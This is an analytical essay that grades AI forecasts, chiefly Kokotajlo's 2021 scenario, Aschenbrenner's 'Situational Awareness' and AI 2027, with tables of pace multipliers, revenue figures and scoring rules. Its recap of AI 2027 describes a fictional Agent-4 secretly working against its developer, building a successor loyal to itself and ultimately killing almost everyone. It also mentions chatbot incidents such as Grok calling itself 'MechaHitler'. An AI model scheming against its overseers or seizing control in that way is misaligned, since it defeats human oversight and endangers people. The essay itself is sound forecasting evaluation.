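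The published story stops in 2026, before the most dramatic part of the forecast. In a comment written after ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo said he had stopped there because the plot was heading for an AI takeover. His unfinished draft put the takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029, and his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers with timelines of 20 years or more had found the story plausible without noticing where it led. A score for the published chapters therefore covers only the run-up to an intelligence explosion.

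### The 2025 evaluation

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, lists everything in the first three chapters that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction and grades each item on Arb's scale. The last two columns here are calculated from those grades.

| Chapter | Wholly right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Share wholly right | Share if partly right earns half |
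|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% | 67% |

The post gives the totals of its table's second and third columns as 8 and 6, but they add up to 9 and 7. A reader noticed this but then wrongly raised the grand total from 35, which was correct, to 37. The post also reports a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the counts in its table give a mean of 1.34. The evaluator changed several grades after showing a draft to others, so the two means may come from different versions.

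Accuracy fell with each year, as one would expect when every chapter builds on a guess about the year before. The subject matter probably contributed too, since the 2024 chapter contains far more about politics and propaganda, and the evaluator's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones. The samples are also so small that changing one grade would move the 2022 score by 11 percentage points, and the difference between 5 out of 10 and 7 out of 16 means very little.

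The evaluator was impressed, and noted that every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, "speculative but on trend". But dividing the average smartness score of 3.37 by the average correctness of 1.43 gives a typical difficulty of about 2.4 for the claims that earned marks, between expert consensus and speculative but on trend. Much of Kokotajlo's credit therefore came from claims that the evaluator thought only moderately surprising. Asimov, whom Arb had graded on the same scale, averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, which gives a typical difficulty of about 3. But he was looking 36 years ahead on average, and the evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair.

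The difficulty of a prediction is hard to judge in hindsight. By 2025 chatbots were widely used, so the claim that people would pay for one looked more obvious than it had in 2021. If hindsight influenced the evaluator at all, the difficulty scores are too low and Kokotajlo deserves more credit than they imply.

The grading was quick. It took about an hour, or less than two minutes a claim, and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, commented on a draft, and several grades changed afterwards, though he did not check every claim or endorse every score. Some individual grades look fragile:

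- The evaluator first compared the forecast of 5×10^25 calculations for the largest training run with a model that had used 3.5×10^24, which is 14 times less. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, also trained in 2024, had used about 3×10^25, and the evaluator switched to that. Since the claim is about the largest run anywhere, the right comparison is whichever model used the most.
- The evaluator thought that fading excitement in 2024 was among the claims that were furthest off. A reader replied that it seemed "completely on the money".
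- The evaluator put the absence of anything substantially bigger in 2024 among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. A year later, an interviewer listed the same claim among his misses, on the grounds that companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed.

The third disagreement is the most worrying because it concerns a technical claim about a year that was already over. "Substantially" has no number attached, and "bigger" could refer to parameters or to the amount of computation used in training. If the graders had fixed both meanings beforehand, they could still have been wrong about the facts, but they would have known what they disagreed about.

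### Grading by machine

The evaluator also tried using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model released in January 2025, to find predictions. The model first listed the predictions in a chunk of text, then looked for any it had missed. The evaluator had found 33 predictions by hand. The model returned 29, of which the evaluator accepted 23. Two of those 23 were new, which would bring the human list to the 35 in the table.

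One of the new claims was a real prediction that the human reader had missed, although the passage contains the word "predict". In an addition to the post made shortly after publication, Kokotajlo noted an estimate that the global chatbot market would grow by about 30% a year and predicted that it would grow faster.

The model also merged several claims into one, as it did with the 2023 sentence about the size and cost of the biggest models. It dated a claim about Chinese plans for Taiwan to 2030, though Kokotajlo had placed it in 2024, and then graded this future event as though it had happened. It skipped whole passages, including one in which Kokotajlo described AI systems writing notes to themselves as they worked. That passage needed two separate grades, because Kokotajlo expected developers to try the technique and also expected it to disappoint them in 2024, with the AI often lapsing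 into gibberish.

The evaluator tested the model's grading only on the claims about 2022 and 2023, because its training data ended in October 2023. The model, which had no web search, gave correctness grades that differed from the human grades by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. By the counts in the table, marking all 19 claims wholly right without reading them would have produced an average difference of only 0.47. The evaluator still found the model's explanations generally compelling, which is a reason not to rely on persuasive explanations when checking grades.

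The evaluator hoped to cut the difference to about 0.2 with web search and a more careful procedure. o3-mini's failure is poor evidence about what current models could do, because they are much stronger. People who grade forecasts now use AI routinely, and the later evaluations of Aschenbrenner relied on it heavily.

### Kokotajlo grades himself

By 2026 the last two chapters could be checked too. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) took Kokotajlo through the whole scenario. Kokotajlo thought reality had turned out closer to the story than he had expected, and said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

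Kokotajlo's forecasts did best on the path from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. In 2021 he reasoned that a model which predicts text could be trained to converse, then to write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then to work in a structure where one copy calls on another and a third checks the result. He called these structures "bureaucracies". Developers now call them agent frameworks or scaffolding, and they call the notes chain of thought. He predicted that companies would switch in 2025 from bigger models to longer-running ones, and that working assistants would arrive in 2026. Collier thought both forecasts were striking, and Kokotajlo said he felt "pretty good" about the one on assistants.

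Kokotajlo's scenario was wrong about how companies would train AI agents. It has developers combining language models with the game-playing AI of the 2010s and training them on Diplomacy and then on video games. Companies instead trained their agents on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo called his version "totally wrong". He explained part of the error by saying that video games require a lot of computation from a language model, which has to process a constant stream of images, and that a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra money. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side.

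Graders will mark this as a success if they check only whether agents arrived on time, but as a failure if they check how the agents arrived. The difference matters for later forecasts because readers would have more reason to trust Kokotajlo about the next stage if he had understood the mechanism. He foresaw the result but not the method, so his success is better evidence of a good sense of overall direction and pace.

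The early Diplomacy success also needs a qualification, because Kokotajlo recalled that Cicero, the AI that reached a high standard in 2022, played against people who had not been told their opponent was a machine. He thought that players who knew might have talked it into giving up its position. Whether Cicero played "as well as human experts" therefore depends on whether the experts are allowed to know they are playing a machine.

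Kokotajlo accepted the criticism of his claim about chip factories. The scenario says that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The shortage did not ease, and Collier said he had consistently overestimated how fast companies could build factories and how much AI would help to design chips. She recalled that almost all the new factories were late and that none was producing in 2024. The 2025 evaluation had counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of these seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none seemed able to make the most advanced kind. The claim is wrong by either account, though Kokotajlo said his wording was too vague to show by how much.

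Collier suggested that forecasters who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also written that self-driving cars weren't coming soon, and that billions of people now use chatbots when he had written hundreds of millions. The chatbot example is about software, so it isn't evidence against her claim. One clear miss on factories and one cautious forecast about cars are too few to establish a pattern either way.

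He also conceded that he was probably wrong about the wave of AI propaganda he had feared. He had also predicted that in 2025 a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly written by an AI, but he did not remember one. Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result, but he often gave himself lower marks than his interviewer would have.

One of the most exact claims in the scenario concerns the cost of training. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 training a giant model would need a tenth of the computation it needed in 2020 and that each unit of computation would cost a tenth as much, so a billion-dollar model would cost ten million. Neither the interview nor the 2025 evaluation tested this claim, and graders spent more time on whether people were excited.

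### *Situational Awareness* and its graders

Aschenbrenner (2024) gave many more numbers. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and that better algorithms added about as much. Together they made "effective compute" about ten times larger every year. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. If the trends held, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies might then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

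These numbers make the essay easier to grade than a story, but most of them are about the inputs to AI development. Companies could buy chips on the schedule the essay predicts and still not have an automated researcher in 2027.

Several people have graded the essay. An audit published in June 2025, a year after the essay appeared, compared its growth rates with public data. In March, Harris (2026) covered the whole essay in *How did Leopold do?* He left the substantive analysis to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had Google's Gemini critique the results in two rounds. A scorecard published in June 2026 reduced the essay to eight predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its author disclosed that Claude had helped substantially with the research and drafting.

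| Claim | June 2025 audit | Harris, March 2026 | June 2026 scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and algorithms | Roughly on pace, with wide uncertainty; the largest single clusters of chips are behind | Investment and algorithms are ahead of the forecast | On track |
| Capability | Gains from unhobbling seem on pace; overall ability not graded | Test results broadly as expected, without the "shocking leap"; AGI by 2027 unresolved | Outpacing graduates on track; AGI by 2027 open |
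| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Missed that they would thrive | Wrong |
| $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026 | First checkpoint met, but growth too slow | $60 billion at best | Behind, but outside the eight verdicts |

The agreement on computing power is less solid than it looks, because the 2026 scorecard relied on the 2025 audit for its evidence. That audit found that individual models varied widely from the trend. Grok 3 was about twice as large as the trend implied, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were two to three times smaller.

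The audit's estimate of algorithmic progress uses the wrong time span. The audit multiplied the published savings from better training methods and data to get a gain of 3.5 to 10 times since GPT-4, then spread this over 15 months. That gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 27 months before the audit, and over that period the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, which is below his figure. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the true rate may be higher, but the public evidence in the audit doesn't confirm the forecast.

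Claims about capability are harder to make precise. Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI would "outpace many college graduates". *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), written after a group of friends read the essay together, finds this plainly true of homework and exams but unclear beyond them. The 2026 scorecard restates the claim as outpacing graduates "across knowledge work", which drops "many" and adds a range of jobs. It marks this version on track because of high scores on tests of office work and coding. Harris's evaluation separates the test results from the experience of a sudden leap, which he thought had not come in the way Aschenbrenner described.

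*Retrospective Book Review* also raises a question about causes. If the jump in ability arrived by the end of 2027 but came entirely from unhobbling rather than larger models, Aschenbrenner's date would be right, but his argument from the growth of computing power would have lost most of its support. Similarly, the agents Kokotajlo predicted arrived on time, but they were developed in a different way than he expected.

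The graders who covered open models, which anyone can download and run, agree that Aschenbrenner was wrong about them. He had expected them to fade as companies kept their best methods secret. The 2026 scorecard puts the leading Chinese open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. Its author admits that the verdict depends on a broad reading of the claim. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner predicted only that the very best models would stay closed, and they have. The author chose the broad reading because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it. The author was also the only grader to state in advance what would reverse the verdict, which is a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

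The overall impression also depends on which claims a grader picks. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, another scorecard, calls his method of counting orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated". The June scorecard also covers a prediction about open models, which it marks wrong, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a US government AI project by 2027 or 2028, which it marks unresolved. Harris added a section on US-China rivalry only after a reader objected that he had neglected a central part of the argument.

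### The $100 billion forecast

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looks like the easiest claim in the essay to grade, since it has an amount and a date. He asked when a big tech company ("Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.") would reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. He assumed the run rate would be $10 billion in early 2025 and double every six months, which he said would "very naively" put it at $100 billion in mid-2026.

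His date is slightly too early. Three doublings from early 2025 give $80 billion in mid-2026. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, which would be autumn 2026.

The 2025 audit found that he had the starting point about right. Microsoft put its AI business at $13 billion a year in January 2025, and OpenAI reported $10 billion that June. After that, the grade depends on which companies' revenue is counted and when. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, supplies most of the later figures.

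| What is counted | Date | Run rate | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest figure in Harris's evaluation | March 2026 | $60 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | End of March 2026 | about $55 billion | 55% |
| The whole generative AI sector | June 2026 | about $175 billion | 175% |
| Anthropic alone | End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI alone | August 2026 | over $40 billion | over 40% |
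| OpenAI and Anthropic together | August 2026 | $105 billion | 105% |

Harris at first called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He softened the wording after a reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially as it was not yet April. The reader was right about the timing, because the forecast still had about three months to run. But $60 billion was already a generous figure, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined were earning at the end of that month.

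Five months later the same two companies had together passed $100 billion. At the pace You and Bye report for the spring and summer, doubling in about four months, they would have been at a little over $90 billion at the end of June, so even the combined figure probably missed a strict mid-year deadline by a few weeks. The sum is also somewhat inflated because, when customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

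Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner made a looser version of the claim. *Retrospective Book Review* quotes him as expecting AI to "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026. This could mean $100 billion for each company or for all of them together. Annual revenue is also a stricter measure than a run rate. If the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate from $30 billion in January to $105 billion at the start of August, the two companies took in about $35 billion over those seven months.

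As originally worded, the forecast should be graded a miss. Aschenbrenner specified one company and mid-2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached $100 billion by August. Strictly, he also meant firms that already earned $100 billion to $300 billion a year, which excludes both. The forecast was still a good guide to roughly how much money AI would be making by mid-2026, because the sector as a whole was well past $100 billion by June.

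## Measuring events against a scenario: AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real events with that of the scenario, so a late event still gets partial credit. Their results have ranged from 58% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on when they graded the predictions and how they averaged across them.

### The story

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever real company is in the lead. The first AI agents appear in 2025. They can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Meanwhile, more specialised agents start to change coding and research. OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres and trains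 Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.

In 2026 Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China's government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one project. By the end of the year AI has started to take jobs, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

The intelligence explosion takes up most of 2027:

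| Month in 2027 | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. | 3 times |
| March | Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", fully automates coding. | 4 times |
| June | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. | 10 times |
| August | AI reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher. | 25 times |
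| September | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. | 50 times |
| November | AI becomes vastly better at AI research than the best human. | – |
| December | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. | – |

The last column covers only algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of normal progress comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the scenario. The tenfold speedup in June therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

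In October a whistleblower reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and in 2030 the AI they jointly created kills almost everyone. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recaps the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

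Kokotajlo and colleagues were much less sure about 2027 than about 2025 and 2026, which they forecast mostly by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research. In the story, AI goes from being a capable engineer to being better than all humans at everything in about a year, but they thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

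### The pace multiplier

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's claims about 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For the numerical claims, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is the time the scenario takes to reach some level divided by the time the real world takes, both measured from the scenario's publication. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

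OpenAI's valuation, for example, stood at $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two to three months later, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months later. Its valuation therefore grew at 33% to 50% of the predicted pace, depending on the exact day in June, which makes a large difference over such a short period. Lifland later gave the project's own figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

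The same ratio can be applied to the rest of the scenario. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and the end of December 2027 is 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the headline result of the February grading, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51. A takeoff spread over 2027 would then run from about December 2027 to June 2029, lasting a year and a half instead of a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the same range, "late-2027 to mid-2029".

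They describe this takeoff as starting with the full automation of coding. That happens in March 2027 in the scenario, however, and stretching the 23 months leading up to it by the same factor gives March 2028. The early end of their range fits the start of 2027 better than the March milestone.

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the stretched dates because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. They put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their model left out any help that AI might give with designing chips, and such help would bring the later date forward.

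Stretching the whole scenario by the pace multiplier for 2025 assumes that the same factor applies throughout. Slow progress in 2025 is good evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues drew their trend lines too steeply, but much weaker evidence about 2027, when the scenario's pace depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work, and that the first does not imply the second.

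### The numbers for 2025

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Verdict of Lifland and Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
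| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Two different curves | One set of METR measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Uplift in AI software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Late 2025 is about where they had put early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, but perhaps no larger single training run | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027's clearest miss was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it to reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5% by then, and only 81% by the end of December. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, progress was less than a third as fast as predicted, since the gain over nine months was smaller than the one expected in three. Respondents to a separate survey of forecasters also overestimated progress, predicting 88% for the end of the year.

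According to a comment under the grading on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI has since stopped regarding the coding benchmark as a good measure of the best models, because some of its tests are faulty and some models had seen the solutions in training. The faulty tests may lower scores while the leaked solutions may raise them, so it is hard to tell how much of the miss reflects slower progress in coding.

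The two financial measures also differ, although both are about the same company. Lifland gives their average as 80%. If the category contains only one revenue figure and one valuation figure, and valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%. Revenue is the better guide to how useful customers find AI, because a valuation also reflects investors' guesses about the future, and official valuations change only when a company raises money or sells shares.

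Computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. In the scenario, the leading company's public model in late 2025 took 10^27 calculations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4, and the company's new data centres could soon support a run ten times larger. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies no longer publish these figures, and the two graders described their uncertainty as extremely wide.

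Uplift is the least certain entry, because nobody observes it directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 after a controlled trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. This lower starting point accounts for most of the bad grade, so the grade conflicts less than it might seem with a later claim that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

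### Two curves for one measurement

The scenario's web page includes a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow on the way to a superhuman coder in March 2027. In December 2025, eight months after publishing the graph, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that they had generated its curve incorrectly, and they replaced it with an actual trajectory from their model.

Progress up to the end of 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as on the wrong curve. It was 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Both comparisons use the same METR measurements. Lifland and Kokotajlo added that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, the result would have fallen between the two.

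Both figures are valid, for different purposes. The 0.66 figure is the right one for holding forecasters to what they published, because that was the curve people saw. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the real world is still on a path that leads to March 2027 under the original model. It does not measure whether the model is right about where that path leads.

The choice will matter even more for 2026. The old model's central trajectory has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of that year. A trajectory from the newer model, which the group adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, has a horizon of about a year at the same date, roughly 17 times as long. One reader asked which of these was the prediction. A true horizon of six weeks would be ahead of the first trajectory and far behind the second.

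The scenario's text fits the longer figure better. It mentions that by March 2027 AI might handle tasks that take a skilled person years. The horizon would have to double about five times to get from three working weeks in December to two working years in March.

### How averaging changes the answer

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions and sorted them into categories. Averaging the categories gave a pace of 58–66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Without the categories, the 15 predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

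The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, where events were mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would need to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The median was 84%, so at least eight of the 15 predictions were running at 84% of the scenario's pace or better. Someone could accurately describe the same grades as either "two thirds of the predicted speed" or "more than half of the predictions at least 84% on pace".

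Stretching the scenario by each figure shows what the choice does to the forecast:

| Pace | Method | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario as written | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
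| 58% | Lowest average of categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the averages by category because they did not want computing power to dominate. They explained that most of their uncertainty about timelines is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and that they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, and the choice lowered their own grade, but they gave the reason in the same post as the results. Publishing a rule with the scenario in April 2025 would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced the method. Weighting the categories equally is also a choice, and it gives a couple of financial figures as much influence as seven predictions about computing power.

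### Grading the descriptions

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the story's text for 2025 and found most of it on pace. *AI 2027* has companies advertising agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 showed it booking a trip, and few people took to using it. The scenario also has coding agents working with growing independence, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought real coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than the story suggested, and that people gave them instructions through Slack or Teams less often than it described.

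Some of these predictions were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves pointed out that the long passages about how companies train a model to follow a written specification were already true at publication. Arb had scored earlier futurists' predictions for difficulty, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did not, so the judgment that "most qualitative predictions are on pace" covers both safe and bold predictions.

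Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the scenario was wrong about one important thing, the size of the leading company's lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but the two estimated that the top American company's real lead was zero to two months. In a later scenario from the project, two competitors are only a month behind the leader. One reader thought even this overstated the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas, and asked how the graders could score a lead without naming the company that held it.

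The same reader found a wrong prediction that the grading had left out. The scenario gave him the impression that OpenBrain would keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months and make great progress in secret. In early 2026 he thought the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. One of the graders agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The omission matters because much of the later plot depends on secrecy. In the scenario, most of the government and the public underestimate AI because they have never seen the best models.

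Readers disputed other grades as well:

- Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the claim about help with bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader replied that the companies had done so as a precaution, and that there was much less evidence that AI helps novices with actual laboratory work or helps experts at all.
- The scenario has companies "frequently" updating their models. A reader who had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B-minus. One of the graders answered that the story does not reach that stage until early 2027.
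- On the scenario's graph, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. A reader asked how descriptions of Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no real model was near that level.

The last objection is the most serious, because a description such as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" can fit a model far weaker than the one the forecasters had in mind. The numbers for 2025 are therefore better evidence of how far AI has come than the descriptions are.

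The graders were undecided about AI 2027's claim that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this case was partly provoked and partly spontaneous.

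### The readings of summer 2026

The February grading covered events only up to the end of 2025. The project's estimate of the pace had risen to about 75% by July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at about 70–90%.

Because the multiplier is an average since April 2025, a modest rise implies a larger change in recent speed. At 65%, the real world had covered about six months of the story by the end of 2025. At 70–90%, it had covered 11.5 to 15 months by mid-August 2026. If both gradings used the same predictions and weights, events advanced the story by roughly 6 to 9 months in the seven and a half months between, or about 75% to 120% of the scenario's pace. The real world may therefore have been moving about as fast as the scenario during most of 2026 while still being behind it overall.

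Part of the rise came from revenue and valuations. By spring 2026 revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the end of 2025, and Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up with the $1 trillion predicted for April. He relied on secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly or recently passed $1 trillion there. A commenter who trusted only official valuations put OpenAI at $852 billion, which was still behind the prediction, though by much less than before.

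### Grading one's own forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they made several choices that counted against them. They used the lower of two sets of averages, reported the pace against the faulty curve as well as the corrected one, and compared uplift with their old estimate although they no longer believed it. They also published a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions and outcomes so others can redo the calculations. They judged the descriptions more leniently, and it was a reader who noticed the missing failure, which suggests that self-grading did the most harm where the claims were vague.

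A few months after the grading, the outside blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of *AI 2027*, and that by the project's own estimate uplift was at only 17% of the prediction. The blog's author thought the headline figure of 65% mainly reflected things not directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as test scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce such a low grade. Suppose uplift in the scenario starts at 1.15 and rises by 0.02 a month, while real uplift starts at 1.00 and rises at the same rate. After nine months real uplift is 1.18, which the scenario reached after 1.5 months. The pace multiplier is 1.5 divided by 9, or about 17%, although uplift is rising equally fast in both cases.

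In this example the real world is always seven and a half months behind the scenario, so a milestone due in March 2027 would arrive that autumn. Applying the 17% pace multiplier would instead put it in 2036. The multiplier is misleading when the forecasters were wrong about where things stood at the start, but becomes less so as time passes.

Lifland made the same argument but described the figure as a pace "17% slower" than predicted. That would be a multiplier of 83%, which is hard to reconcile with how far uplift lagged the prediction in the grading. Kokotajlo's explanation fits the definition, and Lifland's wording looks like a slip. Second Thoughts accepted their clarifications and added two corrections to its article.

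The reply does not fully answer the objection. If AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than Kokotajlo and colleagues believed, they were wrong about the quantity that matters most to their scenario. Their claim that this help has since grown at the expected rate is based on estimates they call educated guesses. Second Thoughts also stood by a broader point about revenue, which Kokotajlo had cited as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do. The blog agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was extraordinary for such a young technology, but argued that it was low for systems as capable as their test scores suggest.

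They also disagreed about how soon evidence could settle the matter. The article had said that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, more complicated change do not differ in their predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that a careful search would turn up plenty of evidence before then, and the blog's author changed the sentence to "do not differ much". Lifland and Kokotajlo had warned in February that by the end of 2026 it would probably still be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

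## Scoring numerical forecasts and comparing forecasters

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner gave few probabilities, so their graders had to decide how bad a near miss was. When a forecaster gives a probability or a range, graders can use a fixed formula to turn it into a score. But a forecaster can get an excellent score by answering easy questions, so graders also need to know what other people, or a very simple rule, would have scored on the same questions.

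### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while one who gives it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

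Under this formula, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they believe. If they believe that an event is 70% likely, they should expect a score of 0.21 for answering 70%, 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 100%.

The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores differ by as much as those of forecasters who gave it 100% and 10%.

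One test of a forecaster's ranges is how often they contain the true value, which for 80% ranges should be 80% of the time. But a forecaster could pass by giving extremely wide ranges on four questions and an extremely narrow one on the fifth. One standard rule therefore adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the range. If a company's revenue turns out to be $30.4 billion, a range of $10–25 billion scores 69, with 15 points for its width and 54 for the miss. A range of $10–40 billion scores 30.

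Any forecaster should be able to beat two simple methods, predicting that nothing will change and predicting that the recent trend will continue. Graders can also compare forecasters with each other. The forecasting website Metaculus ranks AI models by what are essentially differences between their logarithmic scores. It sets GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, at zero, so every other model's rating shows only how much better or worse it forecasts than GPT-4o.

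### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In December 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly from the publication's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

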